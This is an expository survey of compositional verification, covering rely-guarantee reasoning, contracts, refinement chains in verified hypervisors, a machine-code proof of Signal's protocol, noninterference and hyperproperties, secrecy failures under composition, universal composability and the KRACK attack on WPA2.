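- If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

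Here C₁ ∥ C₂ means that both pieces of code run at the same time. For example, one thread may sort the left half of a list while another sorts the right half. Each proof covers only one thread, and the ∗ in the combined precondition requires that the two halves not overlap. The frame rule is the special case in which the second thread does nothing.

If threads share data, they can protect it with locks, as Amazon's engine does. For threads that share data without locks, rely-guarantee reasoning gives each thread two descriptions of single steps. Its rely says which changes by other threads it can tolerate, and its guarantee says which changes it may make itself. Abadi and Lamport credit this style of specification to Jones, who published it in 1983. The proof has three parts:

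1. Every step that a thread takes lies within its guarantee.
2. Whatever a thread's proof claims about shared memory stays true after any step that its rely allows.
3. Each thread's guarantee lies within the rely of every other thread.

The third part is the composition check. It takes *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons for *n* threads, but it doesn't require re-examining the threads' code or considering every possible interleaving of their steps.

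In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two threads compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Thread A subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* > *b*, and thread B subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* > *a*. If *a* starts at 12 and *b* at 8, A reduces *a* to 4, then B reduces *b* to 4, and the answer is 4.

Thread A may be unable to read *b* and change *a* in one indivisible step. Suppose it first copies *b* into a private variable *x*, then subtracts *x* from *a* if *a* > *x*. If another thread lowered *b* from 8 to 3 just after the copy, A would compute 12 − 8 = 4 instead of 12 − 3 = 9. So A needs the rely "nobody else changes *a*, and nobody changes *b* while *a* > *b*". B's guarantee is "I change only *b*, and only while *b* > *a*". A's rely permits every step that B's guarantee allows, so B's guarantee implies A's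 rely. By symmetry, A's guarantee implies B's rely.

The reasoning is circular again. B also works from a private copy, so it can keep its guarantee only if A does not change *a* while *b* > *a*. The circularity is harmless for the same reason as before, because the first thread to take a forbidden step would have to take it while its own rely condition still held. But rely-guarantee conditions on single steps do not show that the threads make progress, since two threads that wait for each other forever never take a forbidden step.

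### Finding the assumptions

Applying these rules is mostly routine, but finding the assumptions is hard. An assumption must be strong enough for one component's proof and weak enough for the other components to guarantee. For example, the file store cannot simply assume that every yes reflects the current policy. Rushby observes that when people develop components in ignorance of each other, it takes "good fortune or unusual prescience" for their assumptions and guarantees to fit.

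Rushby's remedy is to calculate the weakest assumptions under which a component works. His example is a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors receive the same input and a checker compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the pair shuts down. Rushby started with no assumptions and used a tool to check whether the pair could ever deliver a wrong answer. Each time the tool found a way, he added an assumption that ruled it out. The proof succeeded after he had added four.

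One of these concerned a case in which both processors work perfectly, but faulty wiring gives them two different wrong inputs. The correct outputs for those inputs happen to be the same, so the checker detects no fault. Making the checker compare the inputs as well removes the assumption. Rushby adds that engineers often simplify a model by replacing the unknown computation with something like *x* + 1, which would have hidden the problem because *x* + 1 never gives the same output for two different inputs.

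Lamport doubts that splitting a proof by component is usually worth the trouble. In his experience, a proof's length grows with the square of the specification's length, so a 1,900-line specification should need a proof about 1,500 times as long as a 50-line one. He argues that decomposition doesn't help, because people still have to do the same steps and must also invent the assumptions. He allows that splitting is worthwhile if the pieces become small enough for a computer to check automatically, and unavoidable for a component that several different systems will use. The second exception covers much of the software in this field, since a hypervisor or an authorisation service has many users by design.

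More recent evidence is more favorable to decomposition. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split two protocols into components and used an existing tool, Endive, to search for the invariants. Only one component's steps have to preserve a local invariant, under that component's assumption, whereas every component's steps have to preserve an invariant for the whole system. The conjunction of the local invariants is an invariant for the whole system.

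The first protocol was two-phase commit, which several databases use to agree on whether to commit or abort a transaction. The property to prove is that no database commits while another aborts. The linking assumption is that the coordinator orders a commit only after every database has reported that it is ready, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The coordinator guarantees this and the databases rely on it (in the full version, the network is a third component between them). The dependence runs one way, so the reasoning is not circular. Endive took 34.82 seconds on the whole protocol and 30.43 seconds on the three components in parallel, a small gain in speed. One after another, the components would have taken 52 seconds.

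The second protocol was a version of Raft, which keeps copies of a database consistent, that runs at the database company MongoDB. The results were:

| | Endive's search | Steps in the proof | Conditions in the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | failed | 1,686 | 17 |
| Committed entries | 19.80 seconds | 61 | 2 |
| Server logs | failed | 123 | 9 |
| Server roles and election terms | failed | 188 | 7 |

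The three component proofs total 372 steps, less than a quarter of the length of the single proof. This is hard to reconcile with Lamport's claim that decomposition can only add work. But the step counts leave out the work of finding the decomposition and the linking assumptions, all of which Dardik and Kang did by hand. They also wrote the invariants by hand wherever Endive failed. The comparison covers only one protocol, and a shorter single proof may exist.

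One of the linking assumptions is that each election term has at most one leader. The component for roles and terms guarantees this, and the component for logs assumes it. MongoDB's engineers could therefore replace the election scheme and keep the proof about the logs, as long as the new scheme gave the same guarantees.

Given contracts for the components, Narter and colleagues automatically compute the contract of the combination or of a missing component. They extended *Pacti* (2023), a tool that already did this for contracts without a notion of time, to handle contracts in GR(1). This fragment of temporal logic can express conditions on the start of a run, conditions that always hold, and events that must keep recurring.

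The difficult step is removing internal variables. In the file-store calculation, *t* is the time of a yes that is visible only to the two components, so it should not appear in the final contract. Removing it took one line of arithmetic. With temporal formulas, the exact result may not be expressible in GR(1), so the tool uses a safe approximation. Its contract for a combination may guarantee less than the components deliver, and its contract for a missing component may require more than necessary.

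Computing both kinds of contract for the braking example took a median of 0.93 seconds. In a harder family of test problems with true-or-false variables, one of the two removal procedures took 0.06 seconds for two internal variables, 27 seconds for six and more than 600 seconds for eight. With numerical variables, the same procedure took less than 0.8 seconds for up to eight. An exact method based on automata took 62 seconds for five recurring events and more than 300 for six, while the new method took at most 0.36 seconds for up to eight. With seven internal variables, however, the exact method was faster, taking 7.8 seconds compared with 137 for the new one.

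The approximations were often loose. On random problems with a nontrivial answer, the tool found the exact condition to impose on the environment in 35.3 percent of cases and the exact consequence to pass on to users in 78.6 percent. None of the 16,000 results that Narter and colleagues checked was unsound. An engineer can therefore trust a contract that the tool produces, but a strict condition on the environment is not enough reason to reject a design, since the condition may be stricter than necessary. The tool takes the components' contracts as given, so someone still has to discover that the service caches its answers for 60 seconds and write that down.

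## Linking levels from abstract design to machine code

The 65-second bound follows from two contracts. It holds on a real server only if the file store's code, and the machine instructions compiled from it, behave as the file store's contract describes. Refinement links descriptions of one component at different levels of detail, whereas contracts link components that run side by side. Refinement is usually proved by forward simulation.

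### Checking a simulation step by step

Suppose a hypervisor moves a page of memory from guest A to guest B. In the abstract design, the page has an owner and contents, and only the owner can read or write it. A single step called *transfer* makes B the owner and sets the contents to 0. The code instead keeps a table for each guest and takes three steps:

1. Remove the page from A's table.
2. Erase the page.
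3. Add the page to B's table.

A forward simulation is a relation that pairs states of the code with states of the design and meets two conditions:

- *Start:* every starting state of the code has a partner among the starting states of the design.
- *Step:* if the code takes a step from a state that has a partner, the design can take zero or more steps from that partner, with the same visible events, and arrive at a partner of the code's new state.

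The visible events here are the guests' reads and writes. If the page contains 7 at first, the pairs are:

| | In A's table | In B's table | Contents | Partner in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | 7 | A owns the page, contents 7 |
| After line 1 | no | no | 7 | A owns the page, contents 7 |
| After line 2 | no | no | 0 | A owns the page, contents 7 |
| After line 3 | no | yes | 0 | B owns the page, contents 0 |

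Lines 1 and 2 correspond to zero steps of the design, and line 3 corresponds to *transfer*. After line 2, the page's contents differ between the code and the design, but this is harmless because neither guest can read the page then. If A writes to the page before line 1, or B reads it after line 3, the design performs the same write or read.

By induction, every run of the code has a matching run of the design with the same reads and writes, so any safety property of those reads and writes that holds for the design also holds for the code. For example, it follows directly from the definition of *transfer* that B's first read of the page in the design returns 0 unless B has already written to it, so the same is true in the code. Liveness needs one more argument, because code that looped forever at line 2 would satisfy both conditions without ever completing the transfer. Refinement can also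 lose secrecy, because secrecy is a property of the whole set of runs.

Swapping lines 2 and 3 puts the page in B's table while it still contains 7, so B can read 7. The design has no matching state, because in the design B becomes the owner only when the contents become 0. The check fails at the line that adds the page to B's table, even if no test ever detects B reading the page between the two lines.

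Correct code can also fail the check. Suppose a design secretly tosses a coin, prints "ready" and then shows the result, while the code prints "ready" before it tosses. Both can produce the same outputs, but at "ready" the design has already fixed a result, and the code's later toss may give a different one. Proofs of such cases use a backward simulation, which matches the steps starting from the end of the run.

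### Why refinements chain

Line 2 of the three-line program, "erase the page", takes 512 writes in machine code if the page has 4,096 bytes and the processor writes 8 at a time. A second simulation can pair states of the machine code with states of the program. The first 511 writes correspond to zero steps of the program, and the last one corresponds to line 2, which in turn corresponds to zero steps of the design.

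The two simulations combine into one. Pair a machine state with a design state whenever some state of the three-line program is a partner of both. Each machine step then corresponds to some number of program steps, and each of those corresponds to some number of design steps. In terms of sets of visible runs, where P is the property to prove:

- runs of the machine code ⊆ runs of the program ⊆ runs of the design ⊆ P

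Whoever proves that the design has property P can ignore the 512 writes. If engineers later speed up the loop by writing 16 bytes at a time, they only have to redo the proof that links the machine code to the program.

### Where the chain breaks

The description in the middle must have the same meaning in both simulations. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, describe a hazard on Arm processors that shows how easily the meanings can differ. A write may sit in a cache before it reaches main memory, so an access that bypasses the cache can return the old value. Suppose one team proves that the erasing loop leaves only zeros in memory, where "memory" means what a core sees through its cache. Another team proves that B can read only what is in memory, where "memory" means main memory. Both proofs are correct, but B can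 still read the 7 if the zeros have not yet reached main memory.

A proof assistant would expose the mismatch if both proofs used the same definition of memory. Amazon's lock proofs and its Isabelle proof use separate definitions, so the proof assistant cannot catch a mismatch between them, and joining them requires care.

The chain of proofs can also stop too early. If the lowest proof is about source code, the compiled program may behave differently even when the compiler is correct. Compilers routinely delete writes to memory that the program never reads again, which can include the line that erases a password just before the program frees the memory. A verified compiler closes this gap because its correctness proof is itself a simulation, which adds another link to the chain.

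A middle specification can be too weak to support the proof at the level above. Suppose the specification of line 2 requires only that the line finishes and leaves other pages alone. The erasing loop meets this specification, but the proof about the design fails at line 3, where it needs the contents to be 0. This problem takes time to fix but does little harm, since the failure is visible.

### CertiKOS and SeKVM

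CertiKOS, a family of kernels from Yale University, consists of many thin layers, each with a refinement proof. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu et al., 2015) describes a version with 37 layers that can run Linux as a guest and took less than one person-year to develop. Each layer's specification must capture everything that code above the layer could observe, so that no intermediate specification is too weak. Gu and colleagues also extended the verified C compiler CompCert to handle layers, so the chain of proofs reaches assembly code. A 2016 version runs on multicore machines and has 6,500 lines of C and assembly.

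Li and colleagues object that neither CertiKOS nor seL4 had a realistic model of the hardware in a cloud server. Their system, SeKVM, is a modified version of KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor. They split it into two parts, much as Amazon later did with its own hypervisor. A core called KCore, with only a few thousand lines of code, controls access to the guests' memory and registers. Everything else, including Linux itself, runs with fewer privileges.

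KCore has 34 layers, and code in one layer may call only the layers below it. Each proof shows that a layer's code, running on the interface beneath it, refines the interface it offers to the layer above. The proof for the layer above relies on that interface, not on the code that implements it.

SeKVM adds different models of the machine for different layers. The three-line transfer program shows why this matters. It has a flaw that its simulation could not reveal, because the simulation's model of the machine had no translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the small cache where processor cores keep recent address translations. After line 1 removes the page from A's table, a core may still hold the old translation, and A can use it to read whatever B puts in the page. This is the same problem as Alice's cached permission, but in hardware.

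KCore therefore flushes the relevant TLB entries whenever it removes a page from a guest's table. Li and colleagues verify such low-level functions against a detailed model that includes TLBs, caches and page tables that several cores share. Once they have proved that the guest can no longer access a removed page, they can verify the layers above against a simpler model without these details. The step from the detailed model to the simpler one is also a refinement and has its own proof.

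This arrangement reduces proof effort because the complicated upper layers are verified against the simple hardware model, and when the code changes, only the proofs of the changed modules need work. Li and colleagues verified SeKVM for two versions of the Linux kernel, 4.18 and 5.4. The proof also covers KCore's control of the hardware unit that restricts devices' access to memory.

SeKVM's chain of proofs stops at the source code because Li and colleagues trust the compiler. They also trust the machine model and the proof assistant, assume that the hardware has no bugs, and exclude side channels (information leaks through effects such as timing). Evarts (2021) makes a broader claim in *Columbia Engineering Team Builds First Hacker-resistant Cloud Software System*, where she explains formal verification as showing that there are "no hidden security bugs to worry about".

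### From Signal's security goals to machine instructions

AlphaProof Code, a system Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, proves theorems about the compiler's output, so its proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) applied it to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal app's message encryption protocol. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Five people ran the project, which took four weeks.

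People and AI models wrote the security goals as specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed each one. Other agents then searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not make its task easier by changing the theorem.

The theorems cover a small command-line program that contains libsignal version 0.105.4. The researchers compiled it for 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64) with the standard Rust compiler. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) puts the verified code at about 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 instructions. That makes about 46 lines of proof per instruction.

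Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect protocol-level security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The qualifiers "unmodified" and "widely used" matter because Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying the machine code of cryptographic protocols.

The proofs cover the two main parts of a one-to-one conversation. In the handshake, PQXDH, two people agree on a shared key by combining a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then changes the key for every message.

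A simplified ratchet illustrates the two properties to be proved. Each key is a hash of the one before, so k₁ = h(k₀), k₂ = h(k₁) and so on, where *h* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals k₅ cannot work out k₄, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief can compute k₆ and every later key unless the two people mix a new secret into the chain. Regaining secrecy this way is called post-compromise security.

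The attacker in DeepMind's model can control the network and servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything stored on one party's device. According to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the recovery theorem applies only if the attacker does not actively interfere with the next key update.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved some theorems in a symbolic model and others in a computational one. In a symbolic model, messages are expressions, and fixed rules determine what an attacker can derive. The expression enc(*m*, *k*) stands for the message *m* encrypted with the key *k*. An attacker who has enc(*m*, *k*) and *k* can derive *m*, but no rule gives *m* from enc(*m*, *k*) without *k*. If the attacker has recorded enc(*m*, *k*) and enc(*k*, *j*), stealing *j* gives *k*, and *k* gives *m*. A proof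 of secrecy shows that no sequence of derivations produces *m*. Because the model assumes perfect encryption, such a proof cannot reveal a weakness in the encryption itself.

In a computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with a limited running time. The proof typically shows that an attacker with a real chance of breaking the protocol could also break one of the cryptographic functions inside it. This model is closer to what happens on a real network, but the proof still depends on those functions being strong.

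The computational theorems cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with conventional computers, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). A symbolic theorem shows that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum attacker. The proof shows only that adding SPQR, the post-quantum part of the ratchet, makes the whole no weaker than the older Double Ratchet. SPQR is meant to add recovery from quantum attackers, but that remains unproved.

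### What a reader has to trust

The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines whose correctness Lean cannot check. About 18,000 of them are specifications and definitions, and about 8,000 describe what AArch64 instructions do. If those 8,000 lines misdescribe an instruction that libsignal uses, the theorems may not hold on a real AArch64 processor.

Lean's kernel checks each step of the six million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them all, a concern Clive Robinson raised in a comment on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). People do still have to read the trusted lines closely, and there are about 25,000 of them. By comparison, the core specification of the AWS authorisation engine is three lines long. DeepMind's agents also flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to check.

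A specification can be so weak that broken code satisfies it. To test for this, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the code. According to Antipov, one caused the program to save an insecure session state, and the other undermined the check of a public key when two people reconnected. For each copy, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violates one of the symbolic theorems.

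This result is stronger than the one in the WIRED article Schneier quotes, which reported that the old versions "could not be formally verified". Agents may fail to find a proof only because they aren't good enough, but a proof of the opposite rules out that explanation. Still, two known bugs are a small sample, and the test cannot show how many other kinds of mistake the specifications would miss. The agents found no new vulnerability in the current code, but the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet.

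### What lies outside the Signal proof

The anoni.net article and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* together list these exclusions:

- *Key generation.* If the code produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them without contradicting any of the theorems.
- *The cryptographic functions.* Each has a specification but no proof that its code meets it. SeKVM's core, in contrast, takes its encryption code from HACL*, a verified library.
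- *Side channels.* An attacker might still learn a key from the program's timing or the device's power use.
- *First contact.* The theorems assume that both people already have each other's genuine identity keys. Signal added an automatic key check in August 2026, but Antipov notes that DeepMind did not examine it.
- *Other ways of using Signal.* Group chats, accounts with several devices and the feature that hides who sent a message are all outside the proof, as are Signal's servers.
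- *The phone apps.* The researchers expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol too, but the proof does not cover its software. Antipov cites a 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

A proof about machine code is also tied to one build. A new version of libsignal, or the same version compiled for another kind of processor, has different instructions, so at least part of the proof has to be redone. Signal Shot, a joint project of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, starts from the source code instead (Lean FRO, 2026). *signal shot pre launch* describes a plan to translate libsignal's Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, then prove the translated code correct with the help of AI. Such a proof could apply to every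 platform the source is compiled for, but its users would have to trust both Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

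## Why secrecy can be lost when secure components are joined

The rules for joining contracts and chaining refinements work for trace properties, which a single run either has or lacks. Secrecy is not a trace property. Two components that each keep a secret can form a system that leaks it, and a design that keeps a secret can have a correct refinement that reveals it.

### Noninterference and hyperproperties

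The standard definition of secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It divides users into high users, who may handle secrets, and low users, who may not. Take a deterministic system, whose outputs depend only on its inputs. For an input sequence *w*, let low(*w*) be the outputs that low users see, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the high users' inputs. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every *w*:

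- low(*w*) = low(purge(*w*))

Low users then see the same outputs whether or not high users do anything.

Suppose a print server numbers jobs in order from 1 and tells each user their job's number. A low user submits a job, then a high user submits one, then the low user submits another. The low user sees the numbers 1 and 3, but would have seen 1 and 2 without the high user's job, so the server violates noninterference.

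As with the public and private registers, no single run can show this leak. Another server might give low users only odd numbers and high users only even ones. With the same three jobs, its low user also sees 1 and 3, but would have seen the same numbers without the high user's job. The run is therefore identical on both servers, although only the server that numbers jobs consecutively leaks information.

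Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of such properties in *Hyperproperties*. Let *T* be the set of all runs of a system. A trace property *P* is a set of runs, and the system has it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of runs, one for each system that a policy permits, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. Noninterference, for example, requires that for every run in *T*, *T* contains a run with the same low events and no high inputs. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives requirements about knowledge and robustness as further examples and surveys the logics that researchers have since developed for expressing hyperproperties.

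Invariants can still prove some hyperproperties. If two finite runs are enough to expose any violation, one can treat two copies of the system as a single system and prove a safety property of the pair. In the print server example, both copies get the same low inputs, but only one gets the high inputs. The invariant is "the next low job gets the same number in both copies". Odd-even numbering preserves it, while consecutive numbering breaks it at the first high job. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for any fixed number of runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into five shares, five copies are enough to check that its runs never together reveal all five.

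### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers only deterministic systems, but a concurrent system may respond to the same inputs in several ways. Sutherland's deducibility security extends the definition to such systems. It requires that low users can never use what they observe to rule out any possible sequence of high inputs.

McCullough addressed the problem of connecting secure systems in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and again in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), by Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, gives a counterexample for deducibility security.

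System A sends and receives high messages. At some point it sends a low signal, *stop*, and then tells low users whether the number of high messages it sent and received before *stop* was odd or even. A is secure on its own because it can always send one more high message before *stop*, so both answers are possible whatever the high users have sent. System B works the same way, except that it receives *stop* instead of sending it, and is secure on its own for the same reason.

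Now connect them, so that A's high messages and its *stop* go to B, and B's high messages go to A. High users outside can still send messages to either. Two possible runs are:

| Run | Event | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside message | A sends a high message to B | 1 | 1 |
| | A sends *stop* to B | 1 | 1 |
| | Low users see | odd | odd |
| One outside message | A high user sends a message to A | 1 | 0 |
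| | A sends a high message to B | 2 | 1 |
| | A sends *stop* to B | 2 | 1 |
| | Low users see | even | odd |

Each message between A and B adds one to both counts, so A can no longer change its answer without also changing B's. If A and B exchange *k* messages, and outside users send *a* messages to A and *b* to B, the counts are *k* + *a* and *k* + *b*. The answers therefore differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd, so low users who see different answers know that a high user has sent a message.

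The connected system reveals only one bit, but a malicious program running for a high user could choose whether to send the extra message. If it could repeat the exchange, it could pass on a whole document one bit at a time.

### Restrictiveness

The flaw is in B. If *stop* arrives immediately after a high input, B cannot send another message first, and its answer depends on that input. Deducibility security allows this because it requires only that some other run, in which B does send a message in time, gives the opposite answer.

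McCullough's remedy is a stronger property, restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) also presents in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. It treats two sequences of inputs or outputs as equivalent if their low parts are the same. A system is restrictive if someone can also define which of its states are equivalent for low users, so that:

- The system accepts every input in every state.
- Equivalent states that receive equivalent inputs move to equivalent states.
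- If the system can produce some outputs from one state, it can produce equivalent outputs from any equivalent state, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

B cannot meet these conditions. A high input changes its count from even to odd, and the conditions require the states before and after that input to be equivalent. The states reached from these two when *stop* arrives must also be equivalent, but they are not, because B can only answer "even" from one and only "odd" from the other. A meets the conditions because it chooses when to send *stop* and can always send one more high message first. B would meet them too if it could send high messages after *stop* and include them in its count.

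When two restrictive systems, A and B, are connected, the combined system is also restrictive. Two states of the combined system are equivalent if A's states are equivalent and B's states are equivalent. If A sends an output to B in one run, then from an equivalent state A can send an output with the same low part. B therefore receives equivalent inputs in both cases and moves to equivalent states. The same argument applies when B sends to A, so by induction high inputs never affect what low users can see.

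Brackin and colleagues point out that a program with a single secrecy level automatically satisfies restrictiveness if it receives information only from its own level or below and sends only to its own level or above. A restrictive system can therefore contain an unverified, even malicious, program, as long as something enforces those two limits.

### Which properties survive which connections

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains more generally when such properties survive. Each of them requires that if certain runs are possible, then a run that combines parts of them is possible too. McLean compares what happens when two systems with the same property communicate in one direction only and when they communicate in both:

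| Property | What must be possible | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | the high events of any run together with the low events of any other | survives | survives |
| Noninference | any run with all its high events deleted | survives | survives |
| Generalized noninterference | the high inputs of any run together with the low events of any other, perhaps with different high outputs | survives | may fail |
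| Generalized noninference | the low events of any run without any high inputs | survives | may fail |

In a one-way connection, the combined run may change what the first system sends, but the second system only has to accept it. In a two-way connection, the second system's reply must also match what the first system receives in the combined run. Fewer runs satisfy both conditions, so the required run may not exist. Two-way connections are normal in practice. The file store, for example, sends a request to the authorisation service and waits for the answer.

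McLean shows that connecting components can create a real channel, so these failures are not only an artefact of the definitions. His example, which also comes from McCullough, has two components that pass on high messages. When a component receives a *cancel* signal, it may report "nothing to cancel" if no high message is waiting inside it. Suppose it does so half the time. If the component is fast enough, it has always passed on its messages before the signal arrives, so on its own it makes the report half the time, whatever the high users do.

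When the two components are connected in a loop, a high message goes back and forth between them forever. One of them always holds it, so they can never both report "nothing to cancel". Without a high message, both make the report a quarter of the time. Low users who see two reports therefore know that there was no high message. The pair leaks about a sixth of a bit per use, even though neither component leaks anything on its own.

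The properties that survive two-way connections can also rule out harmless systems. Separability forbids low events from influencing high ones, so it excludes a system that records low users' activity in a secret log, even though low users learn nothing from the log. In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) defined a weaker property that permits the log and survives composition. They proved that any property weaker than theirs would let some information flow from high users to low ones. Designers can also keep ordinary noninterference and restrict how they connect the components. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of composing components with feedback that preserves it.

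All these definitions concern which runs are possible, not how likely they are. If a high input lowers the chance of some output from 50 percent to 1 percent, the same outputs remain possible and the properties may still hold, but low users who watch for long enough can detect the change.

### The refinement paradox

A specification can lose its secrecy through refinement even if the system has only one component. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. In a simplified version, the specification lets the system output either bit, whatever the secret is. Here are two programs that implement it:

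| Secret | Output | Specification allows | Program that outputs the secret | Program that always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | yes | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | yes | impossible | possible |
| 1 | 1 | yes | possible | impossible |

The specification does not reveal the secret, because either output is possible with either value of the secret. Both programs refine the specification because they produce only runs that it allows, yet one of them reveals the secret on every run.

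"The system may output either bit" can mean that the system must choose at random, or that the programmer is free to choose. Refinement relies on the programmer being free to choose, but secrecy needs the choice to be random. Similarly, a memory allocator that never erases pages satisfies a specification that allows a new page to contain any values.

One way to make refinement safe again is to use a secrecy property that it preserves. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the property, so does every subset. One of these is observational determinism, which requires two runs that start out looking the same to low users to keep looking the same. The specification in the table already violates it, because a low user may see a 0 in one run and a 1 in another. But observational determinism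 also rules out harmless randomness, such as the visible effects of a scheduler that has no access to secrets. Amazon's confidentiality theorem has a similar form, which suits a proof that carries secrecy down from an abstract specification.

McLean instead restricts which runs an implementation may remove. An implementation that keeps two runs must also keep the run that the secrecy property requires as their combination. The program that always outputs 0 meets this condition, because it removes the output 1 for both secrets. The program that outputs the secret violates it, because it keeps the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1), written as (secret, output), but removes (0, 1), which combines the secret of the first with the output of the second.

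A third option is to prove secrecy again for the finished program, but this requires most of the work that refinement was supposed to save. The first two approaches also require that low users see nothing in the program that was absent from the specification, and timing often violates this condition.

### Universal composability

Cryptographic protocols have the same problem, since a protocol that is secure on its own may fail when an attacker can use messages from another protocol running at the same time. In 2001 the cryptographer Ran Canetti proposed a definition of security, universal composability, that requires a protocol to stay secure whatever other protocols run alongside it.

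The definition compares the protocol with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that performs the task perfectly. For secure messaging, this party takes the message from the sender, gives it to the recipient and tells the attacker only its length. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a simulator that attacks the ideal version so that no environment can distinguish the two versions. The environment is a program that represents everything else that might be running. It chooses all the inputs, sees all the outputs and can communicate with the attacker at any time.

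Canetti proved that one can design a larger protocol around the ideal functionality and then substitute the real protocol without losing security. If some observer could notice the substitution, the larger protocol and the observer together would form an environment that can tell the real version from the ideal one, which the definition of security rules out. If the larger protocol uses the smaller one many times, one can replace the copies in turn, and the total difference is at most the sum of the tiny differences from each replacement.

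This guarantee usually requires some trusted set-up. One example is a commitment, in which a sender fixes a value now but keeps it hidden until later. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that no two-party protocol can achieve universally composable commitments without set-up. When the sender is dishonest, the simulator must work out the hidden value from the sender's messages and pass it to the ideal functionality. But without set-up, the simulator has no advantage over an ordinary recipient, so if it could work out the value, the recipient could too, and the commitment would not hide anything.

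A widely used remedy is a common reference string, a random string that all parties trust. In the proof, the simulator generates the string and keeps a secret trapdoor that lets it open envelopes. In reality, whoever generates the string might also keep such a trapdoor, so the parties must assume that nobody did. The security argument then relies less on the second of the four steps, the rule for combining parts, and more on the third, the assumptions about reality.

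The proofs are also laborious. Someone has to write the ideal functionality, construct a simulator that handles every attack, and show that no environment can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal functionality running with the simulator. The theorem doesn't cover anything users care about that the functionality omits. The basic theorem assumes that copies of a protocol share no secret state, so copies that use the same long-term key need an extended version of the theorem.

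### The attack on protected Wi-Fi

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, has two parts (Cryptography Engineering, *Falling through the KRACKs*, 2017). A device and an access point first agree on a fresh key in a four-message handshake, and a separate mechanism then uses that key to encrypt data. Researchers had proved each part secure, but Vanhoef and Piessens broke the combination in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017).

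The encryption numbers each packet and generates a string of bits, *s*, from the key and the number. It then encrypts the packet by flipping each bit where *s* has a 1, an operation written ⊕. The same number must never be used twice with the same key, because two packets *m*₁ and *m*₂ would then be encrypted with the same *s*, as *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*. The attacker could compute *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂, which equals *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, and work out *m*₂ if they knew *m*₁.

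The attack makes the device repeat its numbers:

1. The access point sends message 3 of the handshake. The device replies with message 4, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks message 4. The device meanwhile sends encrypted packets with the numbers 1, 2 and so on.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The device installs the same key again and restarts the numbering, so its next packets reuse the numbers 1, 2 and so on.

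The attacker never learns the key. As Vanhoef and Piessens point out, the attack does not contradict the handshake proof. It also does not contradict the encryption proof, which assumes that numbers do not repeat. The combination is secure only if a device never restarts the numbering under a key already in use, and neither proof established that. According to the Black Hat conference version of *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker could decrypt packets, take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages when WPA2's usual encryption method was used.

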